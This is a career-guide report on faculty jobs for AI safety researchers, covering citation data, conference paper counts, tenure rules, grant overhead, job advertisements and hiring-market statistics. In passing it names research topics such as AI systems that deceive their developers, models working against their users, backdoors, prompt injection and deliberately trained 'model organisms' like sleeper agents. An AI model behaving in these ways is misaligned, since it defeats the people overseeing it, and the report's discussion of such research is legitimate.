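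The Computing Research Association has long argued against counting papers. Its board adopted a memo, *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015), which recommended that committees emphasise contributions in a small number of high-quality publications or artefacts, such as software. According to Informatics Europe's *CRA recommendations for Hiring, Promotion and Tenure*, the association advised judging job candidates by their top one or two publications and their research statement.

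Ten years later, the association was still making the same argument. Amato and colleagues say researchers have written so much that their peers may be unable to read it all critically, so committees rely more on counting publications. They suspect that this encourages predatory journals, plagiarism and groups of reviewers who secretly approve one another's papers. They consider a conference's prestige useful but not definitive, because weak conferences publish some strong papers and vice versa. A safety researcher with two outstanding papers would do well under the 2015 memo, but no committee has to follow it.

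### Do safety papers get more citations?

The largest count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reported averages of 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022.

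The data do not show that working on safety will bring a student more citations, partly because ETO defines safety so broadly that its average is a poor guide to safety work in the narrow sense. ETO includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and testing of AI systems. It usually leaves out public policy, research agendas and most work on privacy, and an article that mainly reframes a problem is also less likely to qualify. A paper explaining why an image classifier made a mistake would count, but a conceptual paper on how an advanced AI system might deceive its developers might not.

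An older analysis shows how much of the broad field consists of established academic topics. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) identified eight safety-related groups of papers that cite one another, containing 15,197 papers in total. About 6,150 were in groups on robustness, about 5,000 in groups on interpretability, and the remaining 4,000 or so in groups on reward learning, which aims to let AI systems learn what their objectives should be. The two most-cited papers in the robustness groups were early papers on adversarial examples, one with more than 6,000 citations. They were cited so often because a large academic field grew up around the topic, and most narrow safety topics have no field of comparable size.

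ETO also used a model to sort articles. Staff labelled a sample by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. It used the rules to label many more articles and trained a classifier on them. The classifier makes some mistakes, and ETO describes its figures as estimates.

A few highly cited papers also skew the averages heavily. A researcher with one paper cited 250 times and nine cited 3 times each has almost exactly ETO's average for safety, but their typical paper has only 3 citations. ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, show the same pattern. They include 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, which averaged 48.1 citations. Of these, 1,643 were among the most cited safety articles worldwide and averaged 235.3. These 1,643 were 14% of the articles but received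 about 68% of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18.

Citations also differ widely by institution, with safety articles averaging 90.3 citations at Carnegie Mellon and 27.5 at the Technical University of Munich. ETO's averages do not compare safety papers with other papers by similar authors from the same year, so they cannot show how switching to safety would affect a student's citations.

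Candidates should be careful about using average citation counts as a baseline. A safety paper with 28 citations has 1.75 times the average for AI articles in general but only equals the average for safety articles. A candidate could honestly report either comparison, so a committee should ask which field the candidate chose.

The newer release suggests that safety's share of AI research has grown slightly, from 2% to about 3%. The 11,829 American safety articles were 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 AI articles on medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Both calculations use rounded percentages, so the actual increase could be smaller or larger.

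### Safety papers at the main conferences

Safety research has grown much faster at the conferences that matter most for a machine learning career. Of the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, a language model classified 2,328 as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
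|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

This 8.3% is higher than ETO's 2% mostly because ETO's figure covers 2018 to 2023, before the steepest growth. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%. That is lower than ETO's share, probably because the conference classification puts explainability, fairness and the truthfulness of models in separate categories, while ETO counts much of that work as safety. The two also cover different literatures, since most of the 200,000 medical articles in ETO's data would never be submitted to a machine learning conference.

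Some of the growth may come from relabelling. A researcher who used to present an attack on a language model as security work has more reason to mention safety in the abstract now that the topic is popular. The language model that counts the papers would then include a paper in 2026 that it would have left out in 2019. But relabelling is unlikely to explain all of a hundredfold rise.

The growth should make external reviewers easier to find, but mostly in a few topics. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming account for 73% of the safety papers. Only 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities, 27 are on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) and 26 are on policy and governance. Nine are on control, which means preventing harm from an AI system even if it is working against its users. Five are on "model organisms", which are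 models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents*. A candidate in one of these smaller areas can't assume that the rise to 8.3% has made committees familiar with their work.

Google DeepMind was linked to 107 of these papers, OpenAI to 74 and Anthropic to 51. Each company co-author reduces a professor's credit in CSRankings.

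### Work that the counts miss

Researchers release a lot of safety work outside the main conferences, as workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, and whether this work counts depends on the measure used.

| Output | CSRankings credit per author | h-index on Google Scholar | Colorado Springs tenure rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-author paper at a listed conference | 0.5 | Counts in full | One paper, usually significant |
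| 25-author benchmark at a listed conference | 0.04 | Counts in full | One paper, usually significant |
| Workshop paper | 0 | Counts if Google Scholar lists it | Counts as refereed if it had several written reviews |
| Company report or preprint | 0 | Counts if Google Scholar lists it | Not refereed, but can be significant with 30 outside citations |
| Forum post | 0 | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

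Forum posts count least because they don't go through formal peer review and people who use their ideas may not cite them, even when a post changes what dozens of safety researchers work on. The author can turn a post into a paper, but that takes months, and reviewers may no longer find the idea new. Company reports can be highly cited and still not count as refereed papers. Candidates can document the influence of a report or benchmark in other ways, such as by showing who uses it.

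Posting a preprint can also split a paper's citations and downloads between two versions. Amato and colleagues note that the preprint sometimes has more of both than the peer-reviewed version, and they advise authors to link the two and make sure people know about the reviewed one. If safety researchers post a paper months before a conference accepts it and don't link the versions, a committee might see a popular but unreviewed paper next to a reviewed one that nobody seems to cite.

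Slow theoretical work can be at a disadvantage even when it appears in a good venue, because a theorist who spends three years on one result has fewer papers to count under every measure. Some departments allow for this. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Promotion Guidelines* say that expected publication rates differ among subfields of computer science, and a theorist can cite that to explain a shorter publication list. The thresholds in Colorado Springs are the same for every subfield, although the committee has discretion.

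Original work may also attract citations too late to help with hiring, tenure or promotion. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied scientific articles from 2001 and measured novelty by whether an article's references combined journals that no earlier article had combined. Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

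The delay in citations is a problem on the tenure track because the department asks for external letters at about the end of the fifth year, when a paper from the fourth year has had only a year or two to collect citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan did not study AI safety, and citations in AI now arrive much faster than they did in most sciences in 2001. Much of the safety work at the main conferences is also not novel in their sense, since it applies familiar methods to new models. The delay probably matters most for people trying to define a new problem, who would do well to start that work early in the probationary period or have other papers to show while they wait.

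### Grants and overhead

Tenure committees take grants as a sign that other experts thought a project was worth paying for. For a meritorious rating, Colorado Springs requires a computer scientist to be responsible for at least $150,000 in external competitive funding or to win one "significant" grant. An excellent rating requires both $300,000 and a significant grant. A grant is significant if it comes from a competitive review and the candidate leads the project and is responsible for at least $150,000 of it. Candidates get credit only for their share of a joint grant, so two professors who split $500,000 equally have $250,000 each, which is enough for a meritorious rating but not an excellent one.

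These rules don't require federal money, so a philanthropic grant for safety research can qualify. But the candidate has to include the reviews of a significant proposal in the dossier, and a foundation that decides informally may have no reviews to share. Boston University is stricter and expects a federally funded project, so a safety researcher funded entirely by philanthropists could fall short there.

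Colorado Springs also lets exceptional papers replace some of the funding, which could help theorists, who need little equipment. The candidate has to show through citation figures and several external letters that the papers transformed the field, which would be hard for someone whose best work is recent.

Universities charge most funders overhead, which helps pay for buildings, libraries and administration. Each US university negotiates a rate with the federal government, while many foundations pay a lower one. If the total grant is *T* and the overhead rate is *r*, the amount left for research is *T* ÷ (1 + *r*). The table shows this amount for a $500,000 grant at illustrative rates. The calculation assumes that universities charge overhead on every cost, although they do not charge federal overhead on some, such as major equipment.

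| Grant of $500,000 | Overhead rate | Left for research | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | 10% | $454,545 | $45,455 |
| Federal | 55% | $322,581 | $177,419 |
| Federal, with a 15% cap | 15% | $434,783 | $65,217 |

In this example, the philanthropic grant leaves the professor about $132,000 more to spend on students and computing. The university gets that much less for overhead, so a dean may prefer the federal grant even though both look the same on a CV. Several US agencies tried to cap overhead at 15% in 2025, and universities challenged the caps in court. Under such a cap, the difference would be only about $20,000 (last row).

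Philanthropic money for academic safety research comes mainly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is acknowledged in 120 safety papers at the three main conferences. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. A professor whose students all depend on one foundation could lose most of the group's income if the foundation changed its priorities before the tenure review.

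Some grant programmes are specifically for safety research, but they are not permanent, and their calls for proposals may close long before a new assistant professor is ready to apply. The US National Science Foundation launched one called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Its grants were still federal grants, so they could count where a direct gift from Open Philanthropy would not. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds university researchers among others.

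Many researchers seem to manage without dedicated safety funding. A search found links to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder for 150 of 954 safety papers from the 2026 conferences, compared with five of nine in 2019. The search used a fixed list of organisations and missed some links, but the change is large. Safety researchers can also apply to general computer science programmes, where they will probably have to persuade reviewers with no particular interest in safety.

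## Finding faculty posts that ask for AI safety

Few departments seem to advertise for a professor of AI safety by name. More often they ask for "trustworthy AI" or "AI security", or include safety in a list of areas they would consider. A candidate who searches job boards only for "AI safety" will miss most of the suitable posts, and may waste time on some meant for a different sort of safety researcher.

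### Five kinds of advertisement

The relevant advertisements are of five kinds: posts with safety in the title, general AI posts that list safety as one area, posts in trustworthy or responsible AI, posts in AI security, and cluster hires on AI and society. In a cluster hire, a university opens several faculty posts together around one theme, often across departments.

The University of York advertised a post with "AI Safety" in the title, but the post also requires safety analysis, the methods engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm. York asks for specialist knowledge of mainstream AI methods such as deep learning, but only "awareness" of the latest work on topics such as large language models. It took applications from 30 June to 28 July 2026, after most American departments had finished hiring, so candidates who would move to Britain should look all year.

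UC Irvine's advertisement lists "security, privacy and safety for AI" as one of five areas of AI fundamentals. Two of the others, "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems" and methods of evaluation, would suit many safety researchers equally well. But the department, which covers electrical engineering as well as computer science, also wants someone who can contribute to an application such as robotics, manufacturing or power grids. An applicant who has only studied chatbots should use the cover letter to explain how the work would carry over to such an application.

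Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* is harder to classify. The first of its five listed areas is "AI Safety & Trustworthiness", which Binghamton explains as adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection, and robust or secure AI systems. The other four include online hate speech, misinformation, and machine learning for social media. This is a general post that lists safety in the broad sense. Binghamton's examples make it much clearer than the label does that a robustness researcher would fit well, but someone who studies how people might lose control of advanced AI would not.

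Trustworthy AI usually means fairness, explainability and reliability. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* advertisement, which had a December 2025 deadline, offered several tenure-track posts and invited people with "expertise in trustworthiness, explainability, or fairness in AI". An interpretability researcher could apply under explainability and a robustness researcher under trustworthiness. Arizona also invited specialists in "AI-driven cybersecurity", which means using AI to attack or defend computers in general. This is easy to confuse with AI security, which usually means protecting AI systems from attackers.

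The University of Georgia has advertised for an assistant professor "with an Emphasis on AI Security" and another in system security. The AI post would suit someone who works on backdoors or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Researchers who work on control could also apply, since they treat the model itself as a possible attacker, but they would have to persuade security specialists that this threat is realistic.

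Washington University in St. Louis is running a cluster hire of more than 30 faculty across seven schools over three years. One of its four themes, "Agentic AI: governance, society and institutions" (agentic AI carries out tasks with little supervision), covers some safety work. The others are human values combined with creative practice, scientific imaging, and modelling the physical world. Only two of the review committee's 11 professors, and one of its two chairs, come from the engineering school. Others come from law, public health, business, and art and design. Technical applicants will have to explain their work to people outside computing, and governance scholars probably have a better chance here than in an ordinary computer science search. Universities often share such posts between departments, which complicates the later tenure review.

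Many candidates could apply for more than one kind of post. The table gives rough judgements of how well five types of safety researcher fit these six employers. The judgements in the York column are for candidates who also know safety analysis.

| Research topic | York | UC Irvine | Binghamton | Arizona | Georgia | WashU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Possible | Good | Good | Good | Good | Weak |
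| Interpretability | Possible | Good | Possible | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Evaluations | Possible | Good | Possible | Possible | Possible, for tests of attacks | Possible |
| Control | Possible | Good | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| Governance | Weak | Weak | Possible | Possible | Weak | Good |

For most technical safety researchers, UC Irvine's general advertisement is a better match than York's lectureship in AI safety.

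International applicants should also check whether the advert limits visa sponsorship. Binghamton warns that it may not be able to sponsor an H-1B, a US work visa that many foreign academics need. The Wentworth Institute of Technology has ruled out sponsorship for a post that lists "cybersecurity for AI" and "responsible/ethical AI" among its areas.

### How many posts there are

Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, counts tenure-track searches in computer science every year. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers posts that would start in 2024. Wills collected advertisements from four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2023, and left out teaching posts and research staff. The abstract gives 865 positions at 423 institutions, but the tables give 879 positions. All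 but 27 of the institutions were in the United States.

Part of the total is estimated, because about a fifth of the institutions advertised "multiple positions" or something similar without giving a number. Wills counted four posts for each of these institutions with a graduate programme in the US top 100 and three for each of the others, based on earlier surveys of what such departments had been looking for.

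When an advertisement lists several topics, Wills divides each position equally among them. Wentworth lists 13 topics, including responsible AI, so each position it advertises would count as about 0.08 of a position in responsible AI. Wills then groups the topics into 16 areas. AI, data mining and machine learning made up 21% of positions, and security made up 18%. These percentages exclude the 27% of positions for which the department named no topic.

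None of the 16 areas is specific to AI safety, and Wills does not list it as a topic within any of them. The AI area includes responsible AI, explainable AI and AI ethics, and the security area includes privacy. Wills could have put a safety post in either area, or in a catch-all group for rare topics, and nobody could then separate it from the other posts there.

The method would also miss several of the posts described above. York stopped taking applications before August. Wills counts only searches in departments that house computer science, which would exclude Arizona's posts, since they are in a college of information science, and much of WashU's cluster hire. Georgia's AI security post would count, but only as a security post.

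*AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, from the job board AcademicJobs, reports 588 positions at 311 institutions for 2026, with 29% in AI, data mining and machine learning and 21% in security. AcademicJobs does not name Wills as its source, but the figures very probably come from the same series, because the categories are the same and the 33% fall it reports since 2024 matches the 879 positions in Wills's tables.

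AI's share of posts has risen quickly, but the number of AI posts may hardly have changed. The last column below assumes that departments named a topic for 73% of posts every year, as they did for 2024. The 2023 totals are from *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2022).

| Posts starting in | Institutions | Positions | AI share | Estimated AI positions |
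|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 437 | Nearly 1,000 | 18% | About 130 |
| 2024 | 423 | 879 | 21% | About 135 |
| 2026 | 311 | 588 | 29% | About 125 |

AI's share grew mostly because departments advertised fewer posts in other fields. On the same assumption, security posts fell from about 115 to 90 between 2024 and 2026, even though their share rose. AcademicJobs also claims that nearly half of the 2026 positions were in "AI-related fields", but that figure includes all the security posts as well as the AI posts.

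The number of institutions hiring changes a great deal from year to year. Wills found 400 institutions hiring for 2022, 70% more than a year earlier, when the pandemic had cut the number to about 235. CRA's *Computing Research News* reported in April 2025 that uncertainty at federal funding agencies was affecting faculty hiring in computing. The year a candidate applies could therefore matter as much as the topic.

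These counts can't show whether safety posts are becoming more common. A keyword search of old advertisements wouldn't show this either, because departments that once asked for "robust machine learning" may now ask for "AI safety" and hire the same kinds of people. A convincing count would require searching the same job sites every year for a fixed set of phrases, and separating posts devoted to safety from posts that only list it.

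Nine postings for 2026–27 at five universities give a rough idea of how often the word "safety" comes up. UC Irvine has one posting, and Boston University's *Faculty Positions* has three: an endowed chair of AI, an assistant professorship in human-centred data science and AI, and an assistant professorship in data science and AI for science and engineering. NYU Tandon's *Available Faculty Positions* is open to candidates at all levels and in all research areas, and Grinnell College's *CS Faculty Hiring* specifies no research area. Harvard has one posting in computer science and two in statistics (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*).

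Only UC Irvine lists safety. Harvard's statisticians mention "trustworthy AI-enabled discovery", which loosely fits trustworthy AI but is about using AI reliably in science. The other six fit none of the five kinds, if Boston University's titles are a fair guide to its posts. Nine postings are too few to estimate a rate, but a safety researcher who applied only to postings that mentioned safety would have skipped eight of them, including some that are open to any topic. Grinnell especially wants someone who would broaden its department, which a safety researcher might do.

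Candidates can also apply as researchers in an established field. Texas A&M University's *CSE @ TAMU Multiple Faculty Positions* advertised three posts for autumn 2026 and listed seven areas. None of these was safety, trust or security, but one was natural language processing, so someone who tests language models for dishonesty could have applied in that area.

In Wills's 2024 count, AI was the most wanted area at universities with doctoral programmes, while security was the most wanted at colleges without them. A safety researcher who can teach computer security has more posts to choose from at these colleges.

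### Who creates the posts

Departments get most of their posts from the university's ordinary budget, often when somebody leaves. Large AI initiatives also create posts, but few of the recent posts are specifically for safety.

UW–Madison opened a College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence in July 2026 and plans to hire 50 new faculty. Together with an earlier hiring initiative, this will bring new AI-related hires to more than 100. Donors have committed $100 million, and the university is adding more than $50 million a year. The annual funding is more reassuring for job candidates, because a tenured professor may need a salary for 30 years.

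The university expects its new faculty to work on topics including "trust, fairness, privacy and sustainability", but its announcement does not mention AI safety. The 50 posts could include several safety researchers or none, depending on how the college and its partner departments write the advertisements. Those advertisements will be a better guide for candidates than the total number of posts.

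Harvard's science departments got their posts during a hiring freeze. Gerstein and Mahajan report that the dean of science, David Johnston, told department chairs in March 2026 that a joint request was their only chance of new faculty in the next year. The request had to have a "coherent intellectual thread" and some connection to undergraduate teaching. Johnston chose the use of advanced AI tools in science as the theme and won 5.5 search authorisations, which the Faculty of Arts and Sciences will fund. At least eight departments are taking part.

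These posts are for scientists who use AI in their own fields, not for work on AI safety, but safety researchers could copy the approach. A computer science department that cannot get a safety post by itself might have a better chance if it asked jointly with philosophy, law or public policy. A theme shared across departments would probably also be easier to connect to undergraduate teaching than a narrow technical topic.

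Some of Harvard's scientists were not convinced, including the astronomer Avi Loeb, who argued that AI was changing too fast to be the basis for long-term appointments and that waiting a few years would be prudent. A department could raise the same objection to a professorship in language model evaluations, for example. The usual answer is to define the post more broadly than the candidate's current project, as UC Irvine does.

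State governments can also pay for safety research. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has named Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, as interim co-director of the new New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026) reports that the initiative will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state to work on AI safety and security, many of whom may already have university posts. A centre like this can pay for students, computing and postdocs without creating any permanent faculty posts, so candidates should look for an advertisement before counting on it for jobs. It could still provide collaborators, and perhaps money, to someone who already has a post in the state and is working towards tenure.

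Donors can also pay for an individual chair. The university invests the gift and spends part of the return each year. If it spent 4.5% of the fund a year, for example, a $10 million gift would provide $450,000 a year indefinitely. Harvard's provost, John Manning, has led an effort to ask donors for gifts of that size to fund professorships that promote "viewpoint diversity". A donor worried about AI could pay for a safety chair the same way.

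The donor would have to specify the field carefully. Otherwise, one forum commenter feared, the university might appoint someone it would have hired anyway. The names of existing chairs often reveal little. Florida State University (FSU) has been recruiting a "Thinking Machines Endowed Chair" and Boston University wants an "Endowed Chair of Artificial Intelligence", but neither title mentions safety. Most chairs go to established scholars, although FSU's is open to any rank. Universities also give chairs to professors they already employ, which adds no new post.

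Some gifts pay for only the first few years of a post. A candidate for such a post should ask whether the university has promised in writing to pay the salary afterwards, and whether the tenure decision depends on finding more money.

### Permanent and fixed-term posts

Temporary posts sometimes describe narrow safety work more precisely than permanent ones do. Tufts University's *Employment opportunities* lists a one-year, renewable postdoc in cybersecurity. The research centre prefers candidates in a few areas, including "LLM/agent monitoring/verification", which is close to what control researchers do. None of the permanent posts above describes this work so directly.

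A research centre can be this specific because it is hiring for a particular project. A department hiring a professor is choosing someone to teach and supervise students for decades, so it has good reason to prefer a broader field. Safety researchers with a narrow specialty may therefore find it fairly easy to get a postdoc in exactly their topic and much harder to find a permanent post that names it. Counts of university jobs in AI safety should separate temporary posts from permanent ones, or a rise in short contracts could be mistaken for a commitment from departments.

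Job titles don't always show whether a post can lead to tenure. Boston University plans to advertise for a clinical assistant professor or associate professor of the practice in AI, which it classes as a teaching post and lists separately from its tenured and tenure-track jobs. In the United States, candidates who want tenure can look for "tenure-track" or, as at Arizona, "tenure-eligible". Texas A&M also offered some candidates a tenure review as soon as they were hired. In Britain, the word to look for is "permanent".

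## How safety-focused candidates fare on the computer science job market

A safety-focused candidate is someone whose research statement presents AI safety as the main subject of the work. No published study appears to compare these candidates' results on the faculty job market with those of similar computer scientists who work on other topics. Good figures do exist on the market they all face and on how much a candidate's doctoral university matters, and the scattered evidence about safety researchers is easy to misread without them.

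### The market in 2025

The best figures come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends every year to North American departments that award doctorates in computing. The association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* covers the faculty results for 2025. Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors that year and hired 303, or 78%.

CRA also asked departments why posts of every kind, including teaching jobs and postdocs, had stayed empty. In 45 of the 98 responses, departments reported that candidates had turned down their offers. In another 21 they had not found anyone who met their goals, and in 15 the search was still going on. Departments can have offers turned down even when candidates aren't scarce, because several departments often want the same few people, each of whom can accept only one job. A department may then run out of time before it gets to the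 third or fourth name on its list.

Of the 218 new assistant professors whose previous position CRA knows, 38% were postdocs, 34% came from other universities, and only 17% came straight from a PhD. If the 303 filled posts followed the same pattern, about 165 went to people coming directly from a PhD or a postdoc. The departments in the survey awarded roughly 2,200 doctorates in a year, or about 13 for each of those hires. The odds for a graduate who wants to be a professor are somewhat better, since many graduates don't want to be professors and others find posts at colleges or foreign universities outside the survey.

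The number of assistant professors also fell by 6.6% in 2025, to 1,100, in the 89 departments that had reported faculty numbers every year since 2020. It was still 20% higher than in 2020. Promotions could explain some of the fall, but the numbers of associate and full professors fell too, the first time in those five years that all three had fallen together. Departments said they expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later, but that growth depends on budgets, and Wills's counts of advertised posts have been falling.

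The Computing Research Association (CRA) invited 226 departments, schools and colleges to take part in its *Taulbee Survey 2025*, and 141 (62%) did, 133 in the United States and eight in Canada. CRA warns that larger and more research-intensive departments may reply more consistently, so the figures probably describe them best. The response rate rose from 50% the year before only because CRA invited fewer departments, and the number that replied fell from 157 to 141. CRA also gave departments formal definitions of each faculty role for the first time in 2025, so comparisons with earlier years need some care.

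The survey is still the best available, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) calls it the principal source on the employment of people with computing PhDs. But none of the survey's hiring figures separate safety from the rest of AI.

### How many assistant professors get tenure

No national figure shows what share of new computer science professors get tenure. The National Research Council's *Gender Differences in Tenure and Promotion* (2010) noted that even single universities generally lacked data following individual academics from their first post to tenure or departure. The council instead asked departments about every tenure case they had considered in the previous two years.

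Success rates for submitted cases, like Columbia's 96%, exclude people who left before their case was submitted. Georgia Tech's *Computing Celebrates 2025 Faculty Promotion and Tenure Cases* (2025) reports that the university approved all 16 cases its College of Computing submitted that year. Ten of them were assistant professors who gained tenure and promotion together. If three others hired alongside those ten had already left, every submitted case would still have succeeded, but only 10 of the 13 people hired (77%) would have got tenure.

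A cohort rate avoids this problem by counting everyone hired in the same year. The Brown Daily Herald's *Cohort tenure rate drops 20 percent* (2014) reports that 81% of the tenure-track faculty Brown University hired in 1999–2000 had tenure eight years later, compared with 61% of those hired in 2005–06. One university hires few people in a single year, so the rate can change a lot by chance. The ADVANCE Program's *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (2026) found the opposite trend at the University of Michigan, where people hired from 2008 to 2012 got tenure at a significantly higher rate than people hired from 2003 to 2007. Tenure took about six years on average. Both universities' figures cover all fields.

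*Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (2018) provides the closest thing to a tenure denial rate for computer science. It compared the faculty rosters of 205 computer science departments in 2011 and 2017 and found that assistant professors left at about the same rate as their senior colleagues. If universities often denied tenure, one would expect assistant professors to leave faster. Among women who were assistant professors in 2011, 92.6% were still on the rosters in 2017, a slightly higher share than among men.

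A retention rate above 90% does not mean that 90% got tenure. Someone who started in 2011 might not have had a decision by 2017, and someone who started in 2012 and left in 2016 would be on neither roster. A person denied tenure by one department and hired by another could still be on the rosters. Kaminski and Geisler's figure for science and engineering generally, 64%, is much lower partly because it counts only people promoted where they started.

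Most assistant professors in computer science probably get tenure somewhere, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure or show whether the rate is different for safety researchers. A candidate who wants to know the odds in a particular department can ask how many assistant professors it hired ten years ago and how many of them now have tenure.

### The effect of the doctoral university

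Where a candidate did their PhD predicts a great deal about where they will work. *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) traced which universities hired one another's graduates in computer science, business and history, using data on more than 16,000 academics at 242 universities. In an article about the results, Clauset (2015) reports that a quarter of the universities had trained 71% to 86% of the tenure-track professors, depending on the field.

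This kind of study measures prestige by hiring rather than reputation. A department is prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. Researchers look for the ranking in which the fewest people work at a higher-ranked department than the one that trained them.

Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, used such a ranking to study 2,659 computer scientists who got their first assistant professorship between 1970 and 2011. Only 12% had moved up the ranking. To find out what else mattered, Way and colleagues built a model that replays each year's hiring. It takes the people who found jobs that year and the departments that hired, and fills the posts one at a time, with prestigious departments tending to choose early. The chance that a department picks a particular candidate is

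*f*(*x*, *w*) ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*·*w*))

where *x* is a list of facts about the candidate and the department, and *w* is the weight on each fact. Way and colleagues adjusted the weights until the simulated candidates ended up as close as possible, in rank, to where the real ones had gone. They then added facts one at a time to see which improved the predictions most.

In Way and colleagues' model of faculty hiring, the strongest predictor was the gap in prestige between the candidate's doctoral university and the hiring department, followed by the number of papers. They compared each candidate's paper count with the norm for the candidate's subfields, which they inferred from the words in paper titles. Candidates who had done postdocs had more papers, but the postdoc itself added little to the predictions once the model included those papers. For a safety researcher considering a postdoc,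 the main question is therefore whether it will lead to good publications.

Gender did not significantly improve the predictions, although its weight in the model implied that a woman needed about one more paper than a man to get an equivalent job. The model did not account for research topic. It also included only people who had found a faculty job, so it could not have detected even the rejection of every candidate on some topic.

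*Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to 295,089 professors in all fields from 2011 to 2020. It found that 20.4% of universities trained 80% of the professors with US doctorates. In mathematics and computing, 13% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, almost the same share as Way and colleagues found.

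Even after being hired, professors trained at universities that produce few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year as those trained at the universities that produce most of them. Professors with Canadian or British doctorates left at about the same rate as those with American ones, but those with doctorates from other countries left at markedly higher rates. A safety researcher with a German PhD may therefore have a harder time in the American system for reasons unrelated to safety.

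Neither study shows that prestige itself causes these differences, since prestigious departments also admit students with stronger records and give them more resources. Wapman and colleagues warn against using their results to predict individual hiring decisions, because outcomes vary so much from person to person.

Departmental prestige makes it very hard to tell from a list of successful candidates how a research topic affects hiring. Suppose that 30% of job-seekers from elite departments become professors, compared with 10% of those from other departments, whatever they work on, and that 80% of safety candidates come from elite departments, compared with 20% of other candidates. Then 26% of safety candidates will become professors, compared with 14% of the others. Working on safety would seem to nearly double a candidate's chances, even though it has no effect in this example.

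The same effect could hide a real disadvantage. If working on safety cut each candidate's chances by a fifth, to 24% for those from elite departments and 8% for those from others, about 21% of safety candidates would still become professors. They would look more successful than other candidates, even though each would have had a better chance with another topic.

Topic and prestige are also hard to separate because hiring spreads ideas. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) studied this using records of 5,032 computer science professors and their publications. When a prestigious department trains people in a new topic and other departments hire them, they bring the topic with them. A later safety candidate may then have a supporter on the search committee. Over time, this would make it easier for safety candidates to get hired, but mainly because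 elite departments had taken up the topic first.

### What is known about safety researchers

Several people known for safety research became professors between 2019 and 2022. Jacob Steinhardt (PhD, Stanford) joined Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell (PhD, Berkeley) joined MIT, David Krueger (PhD, Montreal) joined Cambridge, and Florian Tramèr (PhD, Stanford) joined ETH Zurich. Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger have worked on safety in the narrow sense, while Tramèr is best known for work on the security and privacy of machine learning.

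These appointments show that good departments will hire safety researchers, but not how often, because nobody keeps a list of the people who wanted the same kind of job and didn't get one. All four researchers trained in major centres of machine learning research, so they might well have become professors even if they had worked on another topic.

Tenure cases are a little easier to find if AI safety is defined broadly. Judy Hoffman, who works on computer vision and has studied how to make models robust to unfamiliar data, was one of the ten assistant professors who gained tenure at Georgia Tech in 2025. Her case is encouraging for robustness researchers, but it is a weak guide for those who work on control or deceptive models, because a committee could treat her work as ordinary computer vision.

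Departures are also hard to interpret. Krueger has since moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal, and academics make such moves for better jobs, for their families or to be near collaborators. Because universities keep tenure files confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a safety professor who leaves for a company in the fifth year expected to fail the tenure review or to pass it easily.

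Departures from computing departments are common. Of the 109 that gave the Computing Research Association figures for 2025, 98 had lost at least one person. Of the 267 people who left, 101 took an academic job elsewhere and 105 retired. The figures have no category for tenure denial, so the 101 would include anyone who was denied tenure and moved to another university.

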